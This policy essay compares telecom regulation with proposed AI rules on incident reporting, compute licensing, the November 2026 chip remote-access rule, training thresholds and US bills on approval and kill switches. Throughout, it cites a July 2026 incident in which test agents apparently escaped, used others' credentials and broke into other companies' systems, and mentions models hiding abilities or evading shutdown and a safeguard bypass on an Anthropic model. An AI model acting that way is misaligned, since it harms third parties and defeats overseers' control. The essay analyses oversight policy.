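The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so much would depend on how the new Under Secretary read it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that an agency must be able to change which incidents are reportable, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees on the change. The bill would let the Under Secretary ask for more information in each report and raise the computing threshold above which a developer is covered, but it doesn't expressly let the office add new kinds of incident. The July attack suggests that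 the bill should allow this, since a list written in 2025 would probably not have included agents leaving notes for one another in a software service.

The staged deadlines need much less adjustment. A developer in OpenAI's position on 20 July could have reported within a day that its models had attacked another company, and within three days which systems they had reached, but it could not yet have explained why. OpenAI published its technical report in late August, a little over a month after the attack, so requiring a final report after 30 days, with an extension for complicated cases, is realistic.

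### Whether compute and inference providers should report

The AI laws place the duty to report on the company that trained the model, which leaves out much of the supply chain. If an inference provider runs someone else's open-weight model and an agent built on it breaks into the systems of a customer's supplier, the inference provider has the best evidence but no duty to report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a report in confidence, so the provider could volunteer one. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but not those from the public.

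An inference provider should therefore have the same duty as a developer for the models it runs.

Compute providers see much less, so they need a narrower reporting duty. But they can detect an intruder on machines that hold a frontier model's parameters, and victims sometimes tell them that an attack is coming from an address they own. Both are worth reporting to the government and the affected developer within 24 hours. The agents that escaped in July entered customers' systems at several infrastructure companies, and those companies' records could have helped show that the break-ins had one source.

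Europe could do this with little change to its existing reporting system. Cloud companies already report serious breaches under NIS2, and the authorities could also ask them whether an AI model appeared to be the attacker or the target. The United States would need legislation.

Some companies should be exempt from reporting outages. The FCC excused telephone companies without their own facilities from disaster reporting, and a router that only forwards requests similarly needn't report that its supplier's servers are down. It should still report model misbehaviour that only it can see, for example when an agent uses several providers' models in turn and only the router sees all of its requests.

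### Too many reports

The usual objection to a broad trigger is that the agency would receive more reports than it could handle. Agents often attempt things that fail, and Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions came from one attack. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day, one in 10,000 included an attempt to open something off limits, and every attempt were reportable, that company alone would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. That is nearly 200 times as many as all of Europe's telecom regulators together sent to ENISA in 2024.

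This is a good reason to treat attempts and successes differently. A developer could report each boundary crossing individually and send a quarterly count of blocked attempts, broken down by model and type. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes an existing quarterly channel, through which large frontier developers must send the emergency office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. Neither requires counts of attempts, which an agency could use to see whether a new model was trying to escape more often than the last one.

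The forms should also be short. The FCC went nearly two decades before fully reviewing its disaster questions, and then found that many had little value. An AI agency could avoid some of this problem by asking for only a few facts at the start and deleting any question whose answers its staff had not used after a year.

Penalties can encourage too many reports as well as too few. The FRONTIER Act's fines reach $1 million a day, so a cautious legal department might report everything. Under-reporting is the greater danger at present, because a developer's deadline starts only when it learns the relevant facts, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. A law could instead start the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have known those facts, and be more lenient with companies that reported promptly but misjudged the cause.

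### Reports that nobody else can read

Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, and a full account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. But other developers use similar test environments and need to know what went wrong. After the July announcement, AI executives publicly demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). They got the report about a month later, and only because OpenAI chose to write it.

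OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Their report is valuable for understanding what the agents did, but it isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests sooner. An agency entitled to a full final report could have asked OpenAI about that decision.

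Telecom's way of publishing incident reports would not work well for frontier AI. The FCC lets agencies release totals that combine at least four companies, which is easy in an industry with thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone who follows the news could guess which company an anonymised incident came from. The FRONTIER Act's annual summary to Congress has the same weakness, and the first would not be due until January 2028, by which time developers would have replaced the models it described several times.

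Security researchers use a faster method: they tell the maker of a faulty product first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the fault. OpenAI did this on 6 July, when it told the maker of its software service about the flaw one day after finding the break-in. An agency could handle incident reports the same way. It could send other developers a confidential technical notice within days, without naming the company involved, and release a public version once they had fixed the problem.

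A company should be told directly when a model has entered its systems. Under the AI rules, reports go to governments, not to victims. On 26 May, agents at OpenAI used other people's credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI had traced the activity and told Hugging Face at the time, Hugging Face could have cancelled the exposed credentials and would have had an obvious suspect when the attack came seven weeks later.

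## Spectrum licences and licences for computing power

A licence lets a government set conditions before anyone switches the equipment on, whereas incident reports reach it after something has gone wrong. Telecom's most developed example of a licence is the radio licence. Some AI proposals would license large amounts of computing power in a similar way, and the United States has done so for some customers of foreign data centres since November 2026.

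Radio stations need licences because their signals can interfere with each other. If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, a receiver between them picks up both signals and may not be able to separate them. In 1926, a US court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce, who issued radio licences, had no power to tell stations which frequency to use. Within months, about 200 new stations went on the air, and many older ones changed frequency or raised their power. The resulting interference led Congress to pass the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to assign frequencies. The FCC took over that job in 1934.

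### What a radio licence fixes

The 5G licences that the FCC sold in 2021 show what a modern spectrum licence contains. Each covers a 20-megahertz block between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz, in one of 406 areas of the country, for 15 years. A base station may radiate up to 1,640 watts per megahertz in a city and twice that in the countryside. A mobile company must offer a reliable signal to 45 percent of the area's population within eight years and 80 percent within twelve, and it loses the licence if it misses the second target. This build-out rule discourages companies from buying frequencies just to keep them from competitors.

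Many transmitters need no licence. A Wi-Fi router works in a shared band under a power limit, about one watt in the band that most early Wi-Fi used. The FCC opened that band and two others to a broad class of low-power devices in 1985, more than a decade before the first Wi-Fi standard. The owner does not register the router, but the manufacturer has a laboratory test a sample of each model before selling it. The user must accept interference from others and stop any interference the router causes to licensed services.

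Power limits work because power determines how far the interference spreads. In open space, the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance:

signal strength ∝ transmitted power ÷ distance²

A one-watt device's signal travels a hundredth as far as a 10,000-watt station's before fading to the same strength, and walls shorten its range further. The FCC can therefore exempt low-power transmitters from licensing without knowing what anyone uses them for.

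### Coase and the move to auctions

For decades the FCC usually chose between rival applicants by holding hearings and comparing their merits. The economist Ronald Coase attacked this system in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. He rejected its defenders' claim that the government had to choose because frequencies were scarce, arguing that land, labour and capital are scarce too and prices determine who gets them. Coase attributed the trouble in 1926 to the fact that nobody owned a frequency, so nobody could exclude a second station or sell the frequency to it.

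Coase argued that if the law defined rights to transmit and let the owners trade them, frequencies would tend to go to whoever could use them most productively. Two stations that interfered with each other could bargain over which should reduce its power. He thought regulators were wrong to try to minimise interference, because accepting a little might let more people broadcast. "The aim should be to maximize output," he wrote. When he presented these ideas to the FCC that year, a commissioner asked whether they were a joke.

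The FCC's record gave Coase plenty of support. In 1958 commissioner Richard Mack resigned after a congressional inquiry into money he had received from a lawyer lobbying for an applicant for a Miami television channel. Delay probably cost the public more than corruption did. AT&T's engineers described a cellular telephone network in 1947, but commercial service in the United States began only in 1983. The FCC isn't to blame for all 36 years, because much of the technology wasn't ready in 1947, but the economists Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley estimated in 1991 that its delay in licensing cellular service had cost the country $86 billion.

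In the 1980s Congress tried lotteries, which were faster but attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, many from people with no plan to run a network. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The FCC's first auction, in 1994, raised $617 million for ten paging licences.

In that auction the FCC offered all the licences at once, took bids in rounds, and kept every licence open until bidding had stopped on all of them. A company that lost one area could switch to another or give up on a combination that had become too expensive. Auction design affected how much the seller received. In an early New Zealand sale, the winner paid only the second-highest bid, so a company that had offered NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. Auctions can't ensure that the winner uses the licence. NextWave bid $4.7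 billion for American mobile licences in 1996, then went bankrupt, and much of that spectrum went unused for years while the courts decided who owned it.

Auctions changed how the FCC chooses licence holders, but the agency still decides which bands mobile companies may use, how much power they may transmit, and what they must build.

### Whether computing power resembles spectrum

Computing power is scarce, since demand for AI tokens is growing faster than supply. It is also easy to measure. An engineer can measure a chip's operations per second about as reliably as the watts a transmitter radiates.

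Radio can become unusable without rules about frequencies, but one company's training run doesn't make another's fail. Two customers may compete for the same chips, and two data centres for the same electricity, but once each has its machines and power supply, both can run at full speed. Computing without licences is expensive but still works, and prices can allocate the chips and electricity, as Coase said of other scarce things.

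The supply of computing power also grows in a way that the supply of spectrum doesn't. Better equipment can fit more traffic into a band, but nobody can manufacture more frequencies between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz, while chip makers add computing power every month. If customers needed a licence to use more than a fixed amount of computing power, more of them would need one each year, even if none did anything more dangerous than before.

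The most serious problem with comparing spectrum to computing power is that their harms arise differently. A transmitter can cause as much interference broadcasting opera as broadcasting noise at the same power, but the harm from computing depends on what the customer builds. A provider's meter would show the same number whether a customer used 10^25 operations to forecast the weather or to train a model to write attack software.

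Illegal radio transmissions are also easier to detect than secret training runs. Listeners complain about interference, and FCC engineers can find the transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. A secret training run causes no interference for others to notice, so a regulator has to rely on records of who bought the chips and who rents them.

A compute licence therefore can't serve the same purpose as a radio licence, but it could help a government control who can train or run a dangerous model. The amount of computing would be only a clue to whether a model is dangerous. Export controls already work roughly this way, and the closest thing to a compute licence now in force is an export rule.

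### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*.

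The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts this business wherever the data centre is. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

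In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so sellers can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS expects sellers and the data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns each customer. It will decide licence applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

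989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100-class chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, at about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them would reach it.

Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a company whose parent is in Beijing. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the customer asks for 300 more, the total becomes 12.7 million, and the data centre needs a licence before it supplies them, even if it imported the chips years ago for other customers. Putting the extra chips in a second building wouldn't necessarily avoid the requirement, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule seems less likely to cover a customer that splits its work among unconnected providers.

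Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same kind of security threat.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they report monthly, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

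For training, 12,000,000 TPP is a fairly tight limit. At the earlier example's rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip:

758 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over a year

A company just under the threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Other proposals have been far looser. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions a figure of 10^20 operations per second for a whole cluster, which would take about 100,000 H100s.

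The threshold does much less to limit how a customer uses a finished model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the UK AI Security Institute's test network cost $168. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, $168 would rent 84 chip-hours, which 758 chips supply in under seven minutes. A company with an equally capable model could attack many networks at once without reaching the threshold.

### What critics dislike about the rule

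John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Much of the early criticism concerns how the government wrote the rule. BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one.

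TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology and security at the State Department, called this unprecedented. He took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. The wording of a press release can't prove that, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce of standing in the way for months. If that is right, Commerce now has to enforce a rule it didn't want.

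BIS also issued it as an "interim final" rule, so companies had to obey before they could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use them to challenge the threshold and how BIS counts linked sites. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. The complaint is reasonable because Singapore, for example, is a regional hub for data centres and technology distribution, so large chip shipments there are not suspicious in themselves.

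The 90-day provision is legally awkward because BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export, and some data centres took Chinese customers on that basis. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable". A data centre that ignores the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs next year's Nvidia chips, but much less so to one that already has enough or can buy Chinese chips instead.

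Deciding each application separately also gives BIS the kind of discretion that Coase criticised at the FCC. Chip policy already attracts heavy lobbying. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang pressed President Trump to let the company ship some chips directly to China and to keep export controls loose. BIS could reduce the room for favouritism by publishing firm criteria.

It has done something like this for direct sales. Since January 2026, it has considered applications to sell chips to China if each chip is below 21,000 TPP and meets a memory limit, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but meeting these limits only makes an application eligible for review, and the seller still has to provide several certifications.

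The rule also leaves a gap in the oversight of dangerous models. It formally repeals most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), including a requirement for licences to export the parameters of certain advanced closed models. The bureau never enforced the framework. Without that requirement, US export rules restrict renting 800 chips to a Chinese company more clearly than sending it a model trained on 10,000 chips.

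Of the four conditions for a telecom rule, the new licence best meets the one on reach, because most advanced data centres depend on chips that US law controls, although that will change if Chinese chips improve. A data centre can observe how many chips a customer rents and, with more effort, who owns the customer, but the harm would come from how the customer uses the chips. The licence is weakest on measurement, because BIS can't use 12,000,000 TPP to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. BIS compensates by selecting customers according to where their parent company is, but this does nothing about a dangerous model from a company in London or San Francisco.

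### Training thresholds and Anthropic's disclosure

AI safety laws mostly use a different measure, the total number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. The developer in the earlier example would reach the American threshold in about 290 days and the European one in about 29.

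On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released some of the best evidence so far on whether these numbers select the right models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and many took considerably fewer. These counts include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore can't have stayed under 10^26 just by leaving that stage out.

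A duty that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, the American threshold may still catch the models that worry governments most, while missing others that advanced the frontier. The European threshold is ten times lower and should catch more of those, but a model that used considerably fewer than 10^26 operations could be close to that threshold too.

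Any fixed number will become less useful as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year:

now: 10^26 operations

after one year: 3.3 × 10^25

after two years: 1.1 × 10^25

after three years: 3.7 × 10^24

In a little over two years, a model could then fall below the European threshold while being as capable as one that only just meets the American threshold today. This is also a problem for international agreements. backslashN notes that many proposals rely on monitoring the few clusters large enough to train a frontier model, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the proposals' authors expected.

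Radio regulators limit the power that leaves the antenna, regardless of how much electricity the station uses, so a more efficient transmitter still has to obey the same limit. Counting training operations is more like metering the station's electricity, because it measures what a developer puts in, while the danger depends on the resulting model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers base voluntary limits partly on one such output, pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Under the proposal, a company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer that found a more efficient training method would rightly reach the limit sooner.

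Loss is an incomplete measure of danger. Kaplan explains that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit.

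### Thresholds as a first filter

Unlike a test of a finished model, a compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because the developer already knows whether it expects to cross it. A government can therefore ask for security precautions while there is still time to take them. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs worldwide, call compute thresholds "pragmatic, albeit indirect". They think capability tests can't be the main trigger for a halt because such tests find only the dangers that someone thought to test for.

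They accept that efficiency gains will make any fixed compute threshold obsolete and suggest using broad capability tests to adjust it. If last year's best model took 10^26 operations and a new one matches its scores with 4 × 10^25, regulators would have grounds to cut the threshold by 60 percent.

This requires a regulator that can act quickly. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a full new law and can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its threshold. After Anthropic's disclosure, a power to lower the federal threshold looks as if it would be more useful than the FRONTIER Act's power to raise it.

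Critics doubt that adjustment is enough. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for such thresholds to work. Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited role for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base decisions about safeguards on better evidence.

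Anthropic's disclosure is a strong argument against relying on the threshold alone, but the threshold can still serve as a filter. The disclosure mainly suggests that it should be lower. At $2 per chip per hour, the training run of 10^25 operations in the earlier example would cost about $14 million. A hundred runs of a test like the UK AI Security Institute's would add only about 0.1 percent. Expert staff and purpose-built test networks would cost much more, but several developers could share them. Testing a harmless model by mistake is therefore fairly cheap compared with the harm that missing a dangerous one could cause.

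The heavier duties should depend on the tests. Testing on the institute's network clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, while a count of training operations could at most have suggested a difference. The same principle applies to Wi-Fi, where a laboratory checks what each model of router transmits and buyers need no licence.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. They come after training, too late to prevent theft or a loss of control during it, and a poor result may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or bad tools. A regulator would therefore still need a trigger that applies before training. It could supplement compute with other measures, such as a developer's total spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. Models trained on a more powerful model's answers should have a separate rule, because distillation can pass on a dangerous ability with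 relatively little computing. The regulator could require testing of such a model whenever the original had to be tested, regardless of how much compute its own training used.

A low threshold shouldn't come with many duties. A university that trained a model with 10^25 operations might have to send the government a short notice and give testers access, and do nothing further if the tests found no dangerous capability. Otherwise the threshold would mostly burden developers whose models turned out to be harmless, and they would have good reason to lobby for a higher one.

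### Tradable and auctioned compute permits

Following Coase's argument, a government could go further and sell the right to compute. It could set a yearly total for large-scale training, auction permits, and let developers trade them. No government does this, and the idea is much less developed than licensing or fixed limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss quotas on chip production and computing use, which would cap the total but would not by themselves create a market.

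A market in permits works best when it doesn't matter to the public who uses them. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally whichever factory emits it, so governments can let factories trade the right to emit it. AI computing doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a government sells ten permits a year, each for 10^26 training operations. Ten developers could each train one model, or one developer could buy all ten permits and train a single model with 10^27 operations. The total is the same, but the single large model is more likely to have an ability that nobody has seen before.

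An auction would encourage the second outcome, because the highest bidder would often be a company that expected a decisive lead from one very large model. That is the case where a government would most want to be careful. The FCC had a related problem with mobile companies, and for some years it capped how much spectrum each could hold in one area. A government could likewise cap the size of each training run. The cap would then provide most of the safety benefit, and trading would mainly decide which companies could train up to it.

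Permits make more sense if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole. An auction would show how much developers were willing to pay for additional computing, and the money could fund independent testing. Selling the permits would also avoid hearings in which officials compared the merits of rival developers. Small developers might need a free allowance, much as radio law exempts small transmitters. Unused permits should expire so that a large company couldn't buy them up to block its rivals.

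Even this system would need a way to prevent unlicensed runs, which is harder than finding an illegal radio station. One proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip performs a fixed number of operations and then stops until the regulator issues it a new digital licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues include it in their plan but acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use. The millions of AI chips already in data centres have no such lock, so a developer without a permit could use those for some years.

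## Permission to operate, exclusion and shutdown orders

Politicians who want to "license AI" may mean any of four powers that telecom law treats separately. The FCC decides which companies may carry international calls to and from the United States. It requires certificates for phones and other radio devices. It refuses certificates for new equipment from certain manufacturers, however well the equipment works. In a war, the president can order parts of the network to close.

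Each power needs different evidence. An official certifying a phone compares measurements with published limits, but one authorising a carrier must judge whether its owners can be trusted. Bills now before Congress mix these powers for AI, and most of them apply only to developers.

### Section 214 and China Telecom

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs a certificate that "public convenience and necessity" require its service. Domestic carriers have had blanket permission since 1999, but a company must still apply before carrying international traffic. If the applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC usually consults a group of security agencies known as Team Telecom. Team Telecom has 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a difficult case.

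China Telecom (Americas), the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, had held this permission since the early 2000s. In 2007 it promised the US government that it would protect American customers' records. In April 2020 the security agencies recommended revoking its permission, and in October 2021 the FCC revoked it, giving the company 60 days to stop providing the services it covered. The FCC found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or misroute American communications, and that the company had broken its promises. It did not have to prove that anyone had listened to a particular call. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022 and accepted that the FCC could rely on written arguments without a live hearing.

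The revocation came 18 months after the recommendation, which is far too slow for an emergency. The permission also had no expiry date, so nothing required the FCC to review the company again as relations with China worsened. In 2023 the FCC proposed making carriers renew their permission every ten years.

The revocation covered only telecommunications services, so China Telecom could keep its American data-centre and cloud business, the part of the company most like a compute provider. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the Commerce Department was investigating the risks of that business.

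### Certified equipment and the Covered List

Before a company can sell a new phone in the United States, a laboratory tests its radio emissions and a private certification body approved by the FCC reviews the results. If the manufacturer later changes the phone in a way that makes its emissions worse, it has to file new test results, even if the phone still meets the limits. Changes that don't affect emissions need no filing.

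A certificate of this kind would be harder to define for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems combine several models with other software, and that their abilities depend partly on that software and on how much computing power runs them. Within days of a model's approval, better tools could make it much more dangerous without changing any of its parameters. A certificate would therefore have to specify the safeguards and tools as well as the model, and someone would have to decide which changes needed a new test.

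The Covered List concerns the manufacturer instead. The FCC published it in 2021 with five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE, and in 2023 stopped certifying their new telecom and video-surveillance equipment. Congress or one of several security agencies, not the FCC, must first determine that the equipment is an unacceptable risk. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones as a class, so the list no longer contains only named suppliers.

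Excluding a supplier late is expensive. Congress provided $1.9 billion for small carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, found that this was not enough, and added about $3 billion in December 2024.

Governments have begun to exclude AI suppliers in a similar way. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. A 2025 US bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would create a public list of AI made by foreign adversaries and generally keep federal agencies from using it. Like the November 2026 export rule on renting chips, these measures depend on who the company is, so they can be applied without testing a model.

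### The president's power to close a network

Under 47 U.S.C. 606, part of the Communications Act, a president who proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency may close radio stations or take them over, with compensation for the owners. The president may close wire networks only in a war or under a threat of war. Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the government ordered amateur radio stations off the air. No president has used the law to shut down the internet.

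In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet companies to disconnect, and most of Egypt was offline within an hour. A few large companies carried most of the traffic, so officials had few companies to contact. One smaller provider, Noor, stayed online for several more days.

A president could plausibly use the American law in wartime to cut a data centre's network connections. But the machines inside would keep running, and a developer with staff in the building could still use its model. The law was meant for transmission and gives no clear authority over computing.

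### The federal review that companies face now

President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 establishing voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (2026). The government also applied pressure outside voluntary review that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

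The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The export rule therefore worked as a shutdown order, with a much wider effect than its terms required. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models.

In September the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A federal task force started work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December,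 and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has a kind of prior approval for the most capable models, but no statute defining what a developer must prove.

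### MONITOR, SAFE AI, FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, comes closest to equipment certification because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, rather than government staff. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law should require every company to have them.

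The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House published as a discussion draft the day before, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a power with no real telecom equivalent. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in *Jacobs, Maloy,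 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would assess whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

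The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

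The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, deals only with stopping a model. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including loss of control, a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.

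The triggers matter a great deal, and the July FRONTIER bill set a much higher bar, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about that version, argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Under that bill, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control that led to its break-in at Hugging Face, but the Secretary might have had no power to stop the tests. Under the Kill Switch Act, the loss of control could itself have justified a suspension when OpenAI's staff found the first break-in on 5 July, before the tests resumed.

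| Power | Telecom example | Closest AI measure | Companies it binds, or would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise a company | Section 214 | China's licences for data centres and cloud services | Compute providers |
| Approve a product | Equipment certification | MONITOR Act; SAFE AI draft | Developers |
| Exclude a supplier | Covered List | Bans on DeepSeek in government | The supplier, through its government customers |
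| Order an emergency stop | 47 U.S.C. 606 | Kill Switch Act; emergency orders in FRONTIER and SAFE AI | Developers |

The American bills focus on model developers and leave a gap in their coverage of compute and hosting providers. The July FRONTIER text defined a frontier developer as an entity that had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that only rented out the chips or hosted the finished model would not qualify. Lieu's office also describes the Kill Switch Act as a duty on developers, although the cybersecurity agency CISA would write the detailed rules on which companies the act covered. The sponsors' descriptions of SAFE AI and the published accounts of MONITOR likewise concern companies that develop frontier models, and include no separate duty for hosts.

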